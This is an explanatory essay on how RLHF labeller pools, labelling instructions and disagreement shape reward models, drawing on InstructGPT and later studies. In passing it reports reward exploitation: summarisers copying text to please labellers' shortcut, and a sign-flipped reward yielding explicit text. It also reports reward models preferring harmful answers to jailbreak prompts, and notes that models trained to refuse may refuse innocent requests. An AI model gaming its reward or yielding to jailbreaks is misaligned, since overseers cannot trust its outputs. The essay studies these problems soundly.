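Together, the tests support conclusions about labellers OpenAI could have hired in the same way for the same job, but they provide little evidence about other people, such as a retired farmer or a teenager in Lagos. OpenAI also measured InstructGPT's quality mainly by labellers' preferences, so that measure could not reveal a taste that contractors share but users don't.

### Which groups do the models resemble?

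Another approach is to ask the finished models survey questions and compare their answers with the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who had chosen it, both overall and within 60 American demographic groups.

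Their measure takes account of the order of the options, which might run from "a great deal" to "not at all":

`alignment = average over all questions of [ 1 − distance / (N − 1) ]`

N is the number of options, and the distance is the average number of places the answers must move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a question has four options. If everyone in a group picks the first and the model puts all its probability on the second, the distance is 1 and the alignment for that question is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

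The models that had only learned to predict internet text came closest to the opinions of moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. These groups resemble the labellers in InstructGPT's survey in some respects, such as education. The survey also included no labellers aged 65 or over, the age group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the contractors' opinions passed into the models, because OpenAI has not made public the labellers and data behind its commercial models. AI21's model trained on feedback did not shift towards the same groups.

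One of the later OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative, while the original GPT-3 scored about 0.77 for both. The later model had therefore moved away from both groups, but more from the very conservative. One reason was that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than he had among Democrats. On religion, however, it came closer to conservatives.

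Those results concern language models after training, when any influence of the reward model has mixed with everything else. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined reward models themselves: seven public ones, tested on 493 of the same survey questions. Elle gave each reward model a question together with one possible answer, recorded the score, and did the same for the other answers. The scores then became shares:

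`share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers`

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, but the groups matched better or worse were largely the same across all seven models. Elle measured this similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the groups in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.67 across pairs of models. It was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), low for ethnic groups (0.30) and almost zero for citizens versus non-citizens (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

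This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, and neither result shows that a reward model takes on its labellers' opinions. At least one of Elle's seven, Starling, came from a project that used AI feedback instead of human feedback. The pattern may also have a statistical cause. Reward models learn from conversations rather than survey forms, and if one gives all the options similar scores, the formula produces nearly equal shares. That model will look most like the groups whose members are most divided, whatever those groups believe. Several reward models could therefore rank the groups similarly without having learned anyone's views.

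Elle lists other limits. The main experiments used one question layout, though a check on a single question found that the rankings held when the layout changed. The models were small enough for a university to run, and most of the data dates from 2024. Nobody trained a language model on these scores to see whether the resemblance carried over to it.

Elle also added a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female", to see if the scores would move towards the answers of that person's demographic group. The scores hardly changed, and most of the reward models matched the groups better without the description. If this holds for other reward models, developers can't make up for a narrow pool of contractors by specifying in the prompt whose preferences to apply.

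### Other pools and the answers they saw

Since InstructGPT, some researchers have recruited much broader pools.

| Pool | Labellers | How researchers chose or checked them |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | about 40 freelancers | screening test, partly for agreement with the researchers |
| Anthropic, 2022 | crowdworkers, mostly in the US; roughly 20 supplied 80% of the data at one stage | spot checks of their writing |
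| BeaverTails, 2023 | 70 full-time crowdworkers | repeated checks of agreement |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | census-matched samples in the UK and US, regional quotas elsewhere |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Participants chose what to discuss with the models, including controversial subjects. An anonymous ID links each rating to a survey about the participant, so other researchers can see who preferred what. Preferences varied by region, with one model ranking seven places higher among African participants than overall and another ranking seven places lower among Asian participants. But all the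 participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Community Alignment is larger, with 233,319 comparisons in several languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created it, argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that recruiting a broader pool of labellers isn't enough, because labellers can only choose among the answers they see. In their example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers are secular, the labellers' choices can't reveal this difference.

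To find out how often this happens, the researchers commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as a question about travel. The researchers had selected some of the answers to express contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. The English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, in a range that covered only 41% of the participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, at least one leaned towards traditional values in only 15% of the sets on average.

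A simple change to the prompt made traditional answers much more common. When the researchers asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included a traditional one. They then tested several training methods on answers to PRISM's prompts. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the methods worked poorly for teaching a preference for traditional values or any other value tested. All of the methods did better with answers that a single model had written under the new prompt.

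InstructGPT's labellers faced a similar limit, since most of the answers they ranked came from models that had learned from their own team's examples.

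## How labelling instructions define a good answer

A labeller's ranking also depends on the researchers' instructions. Suppose a labeller loves detail and prefers the page-long answer about the salty sea. If her instructions penalise long answers, she will rank the short one first. The reward model is trained only on that ranking, which is her honest judgement of which answer better fits the instructions and may not match her own preference.

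Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their instructions influenced the preferences they recorded, as did the fact that labelling was a paid job.

### OpenAI's criteria

The instructions printed in their paper are for the final evaluations, in which labellers compared the finished models and judged whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless.

| Criterion | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
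| Helpful | follows the user's intention and helps with the task | clear language; answering the question the user meant to ask; no rambling |
| Truthful | accurate and not misleading | no invented details in a summary; correcting a false premise |
| Harmless | causes no harm to people, property, the environment or important institutions | respect for others; no bad practical advice; no violent content unless the user asked for it |

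Some of the instructions overrode labellers' own habits. For example, labellers were not supposed to read "football" as American football, even if they were American and would naturally read it that way.

When the criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Labellers were to prefer a more helpful answer only if three conditions all held:

- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
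- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task did not seem to be in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for five ideas for a whale-themed birthday party. One answer gives five inventive ideas but overstates the length of a blue whale by a metre. The other gives two dull ideas and makes no mistakes. All three conditions hold, so labellers should prefer the inventive answer.

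If two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI told labellers to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower. For borderline cases, it asked them which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This question lets personal taste affect the ranking again, but only taste in customer assistants, so a labeller who enjoys sarcasm from friends may still prefer an answer without it.

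Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles are rarely enough to show how they apply to a particular case, so somebody has to make a further judgement. The customer assistant is an example, since a helpful, truthful and harmless answer need not sound like customer service. Labellers also had to decide what counted as "much" more helpful or "slightly" less truthful.

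### Different priorities in training and evaluation

When labelling the training data, OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

An invented request shows the difference: "Write a label for my homemade elderberry syrup saying that it cures flu."

- Answer 1 is an attractive label promising to cure flu in two days.
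- Answer 2 is a plainer label for "a warming winter drink", with a note that elderberry syrup is not a proven cure for flu.

Answer 1 ranks first under the training rule because it does what the customer asked, but answer 2 ranks first under the evaluation rule. The exception for very helpful answers doesn't apply, because the subject is medical and the false claim is serious.

The reward model learned the training rule. Rankings like the first would make it score answer 1 above answer 2, and the policy would become more likely to write such labels. If OpenAI had given the same 40 people the evaluation rule, they would have taught the reward model the opposite, even with the same tastes.

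Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about", but they did not put them first in training, because that would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. The right amount of caution depends on the application, since someone building a filter for abusive text may need abusive examples. A model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work. As a result, the models follow an instruction in most cases even if doing so could cause harm, which they described as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When a prompt asked for maximum bias, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

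The labellers who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons were applying the evaluation rule, so InstructGPT did well by a standard its reward model had not learned. The two rules probably favour the same answer on most prompts, especially when GPT-3 fails to answer at all, and cases like the syrup label may be too rare to affect the average much.

The instructions also changed during the project. OpenAI revised confusing passages and altered the checklist of faults as it learned what it wanted to measure. It replaced a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" with narrower ones, because labellers had to guess too much about how people would use the text. The researchers settled edge cases in the chat room. Two comparisons made months apart could therefore reflect different rules, but the reward model's loss treats them alike.

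### From instructions to behaviour

InstructGPT gave a hedged answer when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, and an instruction to its labellers may be part of the reason. Only the last words of the answer mentioned that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin, which the researchers thought was the likely result. They suspected that labellers favoured hedged answers partly because they had been told to reward epistemic humility.

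This is a conjecture, and testing it would require training a second model on rankings collected without that instruction. Some of the hedging could also have come from the example answers in step 1, which labellers wrote under OpenAI's instructions too. Hedging also makes answers longer, and people often rate longer answers higher.

The evaluation instructions in the InstructGPT paper don't mention epistemic humility, and one of their examples discourages hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise instead of saying that it's "not totally clear". A labeller following that example would have rejected InstructGPT's reply about eating socks.

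A programming error at OpenAI three years earlier gives clearer evidence that instructions can shape behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues had asked labellers to choose the happiest continuation of a passage from a book, and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative even if it was cheerful. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards the lowest scores. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

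Gaps in the instructions can matter too. Labellers on the same project were to favour summaries that were useful, made sense on their own and accurately gave the important points. They were to mark down summaries that included information not in the source, but the instructions didn't mention copying. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles.

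One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the copying model and found that 26 and 29 were accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. If so, the labellers followed the researchers' instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

But labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people, for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the labellers evaluated. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which let them work faster. Collecting labels continuously during training made this harder to catch. If the researchers were right, the reward model had learned the labellers' shortcut rather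 than the instructions or the labellers' taste in summaries.

### Labelling with little guidance

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely left crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. This keeps the researchers' definitions out of the data, but each worker then has to supply their own. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These three could each choose a different answer to "I failed my driving test again", even if they agreed about which answer was the most informative and which the most supportive.

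Giving each labeller the same comparison twice would not reveal that labellers interpret the question differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. When labellers disagree for this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question rather than treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studied how labellers use this freedom in two public datasets, including Anthropic's. It took a list of principles and assessed which answer each would favour. Sometimes all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, but often they conflicted or none of them settled the choice, which left labellers a great deal of discretion. Labellers also often chose the answer that the principles counted against. The paper calls such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for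 Anthropic's crowdworkers, because they were using their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful" rather than applying a list.

People asked for their personal preference may not choose consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions avoided suggesting that a more personalised answer was better. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The sample was small, but the researchers responded to the inconsistency by testing their models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better".

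### Experiments that change the instructions

Ouyang and colleagues said more research was needed on how different instructions affect labels and, through them, a model's behaviour. Later experiments have tested some of these effects.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes taken by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. People could judge a route by the points collected so far or by the quality of the vehicle's decisions. For instance, a detour for a coin might collect more points at first than heading straight for the goal.

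People trained to use one of these rules followed it closely in their choices, although the value of coins and goals had not changed. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only for some rules in some settings. In a follow-up, people who had to learn a rule and apply it to a new task didn't conform to it, perhaps because they were tired. The study used simulated routes rather than chatbot answers, but it shows that instructions can change people's stated preferences without changing what they value.

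Background information can also change labellers' preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), 259 people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. Their preferences shifted when the researchers changed what participants believed about the car's abilities.

The rating scale can also affect the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity of answers on a five-point scale. They then merged these ratings into three-point and two-point versions, and trained seven language models on each of the three scales. On their measure, toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale.

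Nobody gave new ratings on the shorter scales, so the differences come from discarding information, including all the neutral ratings in the two-point version. People who saw only two options might have answered differently. The training method also had no separate reward model. None of these studies tested InstructGPT's reversal directly, which would mean having the same labellers rank the same answers under both rules, then training one model on each set of rankings.

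### AI judges and rubrics

Once the criteria are in writing, a language model can apply them in place of a labeller. It reads the prompt, the answers and the criteria (often called a rubric), then scores the answers or picks the best one. Developers can use its judgements as rewards. Unlike a program that checks arithmetic, the model has to interpret words like "helpful".

Anthropic's Constitutional AI is an early example of a method in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles. According to Buyl and colleagues, each comparison uses only one principle, chosen at random, so when two principles conflict, the result depends partly on which one is chosen. In early 2025, they also compared several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the human choices in their datasets, and found that the models ranked the principles significantly differently from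 people.

AI judges don't always benefit from more criteria. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the judge picks the best of several answers. The small model Qwen3-8B was right 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% when it first wrote its own rubric for each question. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored about 68% either way. The rubrics often lacked a criterion that mattered or applied one too rigidly. Yue and colleagues think this was mainly because the model wrote each rubric before seeing the answers.

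They got much better results by fitting the guidance to examples. For each subject area, they took 100 cases with a known best answer. A language model drafted several evaluation procedures, and the researchers kept the one that picked the best answer most often. With this guidance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new cases rose to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's to 86.8%. In *AIR* (2025), by contrast, models trained on an AI judge's labels did best when the judge scored each answer separately, without complex guidelines.

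If an AI judge compares the answers, people still have to choose the criteria, decide which takes priority and establish the right answers for the test cases. InstructGPT's labellers supplied about 33,000 rankings, whereas Yue and colleagues needed only 100 cases per subject, so a mistake in one of those cases could matter much more. The judge's interpretation of the criteria also affects the comparisons. Replacing labellers with a rubric therefore gives more influence to the people who write and test the rubric, and to the model that applies it.

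### How detailed should instructions be?

Detailed instructions help labellers answer the same question. Unless they do, no one can interpret their disagreements. Instructions can also convey expertise. Most labellers can't tell whether a drug dose is safe, but a doctor can write down which warnings an answer should include. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. Written instructions also make it easier to hold researchers to account. Anyone can read OpenAI's rule about high-stakes tasks and object to it, but they would have to infer the priorities of Anthropic's crowdworkers from thousands of choices.

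Detailed instructions give more power to the people who write them. OpenAI had already screened its labellers partly for agreement with its researchers, and the instructions moved their rankings further towards the researchers' views. Ali and colleagues similarly object that Constitutional AI, by fixing the principles in advance, bypasses disagreement among people and may impose a narrow set of values. A published list of principles can also mislead the public if labellers or models settle the hard cases in some other way, a problem Buyl and colleagues call "alignment-washing".

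Labellers still disagree when they find their instructions clear. All 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet pairs of labellers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons.

The case for detailed labelling instructions is strongest where some people know more than others, as with drug doses. It is weaker for questions such as whether a message of condolence should mention God, because a detailed rule would make labellers' choices more consistent mainly by replacing their views with the researchers'.

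## What one score leaves out when labellers disagree

Pairs of InstructGPT's labellers chose the same answer 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and pairs of held-out labellers did so 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Choosing at random, two people would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, and pointed out that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries the researchers themselves had agreed only 73 ± 4% of the time.

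Very different patterns of opinion can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose that on every comparison 84% of labellers favour one answer and 16% the other. Two labellers picked at random will then agree about 73% of the time. They will also agree about 73% of the time if everyone favours the same answer on 45% of comparisons and opinion splits evenly on the rest. The best possible reward model would predict 84% of individual choices in the first case but only about 73% in the second. OpenAI's reward models predicted about 72%, so they would have had a lot of room to improve in the first case and almost none in the second.

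### One label per comparison

Telling these cases apart requires several people's labels on the same comparison. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of them.

Suppose a labeller ranks the page-long answer about the salty sea above the short one. She may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong one. She may have found the two about equally good and picked one because she had to. Or she may believe that children deserve the whole story, and would make the same choice every time. The training data contain the same comparison in all three cases, but a developer would want to correct a mistake, treat a near-tie as a near-tie, and perhaps serve people with different values differently.

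Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem if they are anonymous and everyone has to choose, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. If labels split evenly between the two answers, any of these populations could have produced them:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
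| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose short, half always long | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking people twice reveals the divided population, and offering a "no preference" option reveals the indifferent one. The gap between the two rates of disagreement also gives a measure of how much disagreement lasts:

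`lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate between two people − rate within one person)`

Lasting disagreement between labellers is scored from 0 to 1. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other about 27% of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often labellers repeated their own choices, so lasting disagreement could have been anything from 0 to 0.55. OpenAI also left recorded ties out of the training data.

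Even this measure can be inaccurate. If people remember their first answer, their preferences will look more stable than they are, and consistent differences in how people read the instructions will count as lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

Few published datasets have several labels per comparison. One that does, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha attributes this to the choice of labeller pool, but random mistakes alone could explain it. If each labeller picked the better answer 82% of the time and never declared a tie, the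 groups would pick opposite winners about as often.

Averages can hide such disagreement. The experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order, but Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range, switching the pool of labellers would have changed at least one model's rank 86% of the time.

### When the minority cares more

A comparison doesn't record how much the labeller cares, either. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer a short answer, which is worth 1 to them, while the long one is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer the long answer, which is worth 10 to them, while the short one is worth 0. The average benefits are:

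- short answer: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- long answer: 0.4 × 10 = 4

If 60% of labellers prefer a short answer to a long one, and everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the short answer wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, and the policy learns to write short answers. The comparisons would be the same however strongly the minority preferred the long answer.

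*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but some lose information they need to afford college.

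People who care little may also choose less consistently, which gives the others more influence. If labellers choose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the 60% who slightly prefer the short answer would pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer the long answer would almost never pick the short one. The long answer, which has the higher average benefit, would then win 56% of comparisons.

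But this correction is limited, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. If the short answer were worth 3 to the majority, they would pick it 95% of the time and it would win again with 57% of the pooled choices, even though the long answer would still have the higher average benefit, 4 to 1.8. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooled percentages can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average benefit unless people's chance of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooled comparisons do rank answers by average benefit if opinions about every answer vary around its average in the same way.

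Maximizing average benefit may not be the right aim. It requires comparing one person's 10 with another's 1, and it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Given two answers, the reward model gives a higher score to the one preferred in most labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks three or more answers by their Borda count. To find an answer's Borda count, take the share of people who prefer it to each other answer, then average those shares.

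This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short:

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Borda count | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

The medium answer gets the highest score. The scores predict that 58% of people would choose it over the short answer, but only 40% would. These are still the best scores available, because any change that corrected this prediction would make others worse.

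If an answer wins more often in the data than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, so training stops only when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank answers by their real average win rate, which is the Borda count order. This proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with each pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any answer any score.

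The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. If the language model had never written the long answer, the short one would have come first. If it had written several near-copies of the long answer, the medium answer's lead would have grown even though no labeller's opinion had changed. Labellers could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the medium answer last, the short one would win.

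According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may suit a customer assistant, but critics have long complained that the Borda count rewards blandness.

Developers can use another rule, sometimes without realising it. If they collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority verdict, the reward model ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. That would put the short answer first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that approximate different voting rules, so developers can choose one deliberately.

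Sometimes no set of scores fits the labellers' preferences well. Suppose three labellers rank answers 1, 2 and 3 in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two-thirds of them prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. To predict this, a reward model would have to score each answer 0.69 above the next, including answer 3 above answer 1, which is impossible. The best it can do is score all three equally, and those scores don't show that the labellers had strong and opposite views.

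In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show that a more capable reward model doesn't remove this difficulty. They divide a reward model's error into a part that comes from treating different answers as the same and a part that comes from conflicts no scores can resolve. A model that detected only whether an answer was correct would treat the short and long answers about the sea alike. A model that also detects length can tell them apart, but then it has to reconcile people's conflicting views about length.

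In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. This probably reflects the limits of training, since a more detailed model could in principle ignore the extra detail and do no worse.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains the policy to write answers that people would choose at least half the time over those of any rival policy. If equal majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. But this method relies on the same pooled percentages as a reward model, so if 60% of people slightly prefer the short answer and 40% strongly prefer the long one, the policy always gives the short one.

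### More than one acceptable answer

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that training for a single winning answer can suppress other valid answers. Their example is a question asking which year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A labeller in Sabah might prefer 1963 and one in Kuala Lumpur 1957, though each might accept the other's answer.

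In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on locally relevant subjects. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers, marking each answer acceptable or not and briefly explaining why. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. The answer shown third won on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

The study is small, and a "majority" means two people out of three. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted answer, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people were often satisfied with several answers, but not that the answers reflected distinct cultural viewpoints. The written explanations are better evidence of such differences.

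A ranking would have hidden how satisfied the labellers were. But a reward model trained on rankings can still give two answers high scores, so a policy may still produce the lower-ranked one as well as the winner. Some cases also don't require a choice. For example, the best answer about Malaysia's independence probably gives both dates.

### Did the labeller have a preference?

These arguments assume that each person has a stable preference to pool. Ghafouri and colleagues questioned this using PRISM and a second public dataset, PluriHarms, in which participants rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to very similar material, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In an appendix, they counted far more pairs and found 55%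 inconsistent in PRISM.

One PRISM participant saw the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant saw two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording, and rated one 100 and the other 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical but the ratings were inconsistent. There were only 44:

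| Interpretation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person had no real preference | 25 |
| The person formed a preference on the spot | 14 |
| The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 |

The researchers assigned these categories by reading the cases, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such material. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as showing no preference, but this follows largely from how they defined the category. PRISM's participants often saw several models' answers side by side, so someone might rate a greeting 100 next to worse ones and 50 next to better ones. The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, so the table cannot show how common each problem is overall.

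The figure of 18.6% for flipped harm verdicts comes from an analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset of 150 prompts. The analysis split participants into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then simulated five-person panels. Compared with panels drawn from all participants, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these counts, 28 prompts out of 150. If so, removing only the less consistent half would have flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11%.

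The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not just random noise that averages out. But Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how little a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy. Someone who carefully distinguished mild privacy questions from serious ones could count as inconsistent. They leave open whether removing such people would produce a better reward model.

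InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings rather than marks, so the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to what InstructGPT's labellers did. People in that test made the same choice 68% of the time, as we would expect if they picked the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time. When they had first called an answer "much better", they favoured it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

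Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as was probably the case in many of the comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Doubts about whether preferences are stable matter more for questions such as whether a chatbot should call a celebrity a good role model.

Statisticians can also reply that better noise models would help, such as ones that allow some labellers or prompts to be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but object that a person with no preference needs different treatment from one whose preference depends on the wording. A noise model can't tell these two people apart if each has judged each comparison only once, which is a reason to collect better data as well.

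Ouyang and colleagues aimed only to align a model with a "specific human reference group", not with humanity. The labellers within that group still disagreed with one another, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average preference might be the wrong target in such cases.

### Keeping the disagreement, and what it costs

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that labellers repeat 5–8% of their items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. For InstructGPT, 5% would have meant about 1,650 extra rankings, or roughly 41 per labeller. Developers could have used these repeats to find careless labellers and make a rough estimate of lasting disagreement, but not to identify most of the contested comparisons. Identifying those requires several people to label each comparison, and even getting a second opinion on everything would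 have doubled the work. Developers also need to record who gave each label, which some published datasets leave out.

With several labels per comparison, a reward model can learn that 60% of people chose the short answer, not just that it won. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that an ordinary score can express this only through a smaller gap between the two answers' scores. The resulting gap of 0.41 could mean that everyone slightly prefers the short answer or that people are split into two camps.

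**Scores with a spread.** A reward model can instead predict a range of opinion about each answer, described by a mean m and a standard deviation s:

`P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )`

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A large s marks an answer that people view very differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They also tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. They then trained a model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. The failure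 rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

But comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every m and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per answer, which record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. In their experiments other AI models supplied these labels, so the spread partly reflected those models' judgements. OpenAI could have derived them from its labellers' 1-to-7 ratings. Developers also have to decide how heavily to penalise disagreement. Scoring an answer by its least favourable judgement is prudent when the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, but would lead to dull poetry.

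**Separate or personal reward models.** Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that could adopt the preferences of particular groups, which requires enough comparisons from each group. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but that two per person can be enough under certain conditions. InstructGPT's labellers each ranked hundreds of sets of answers, so the amount of data per person may not have been an obstacle.

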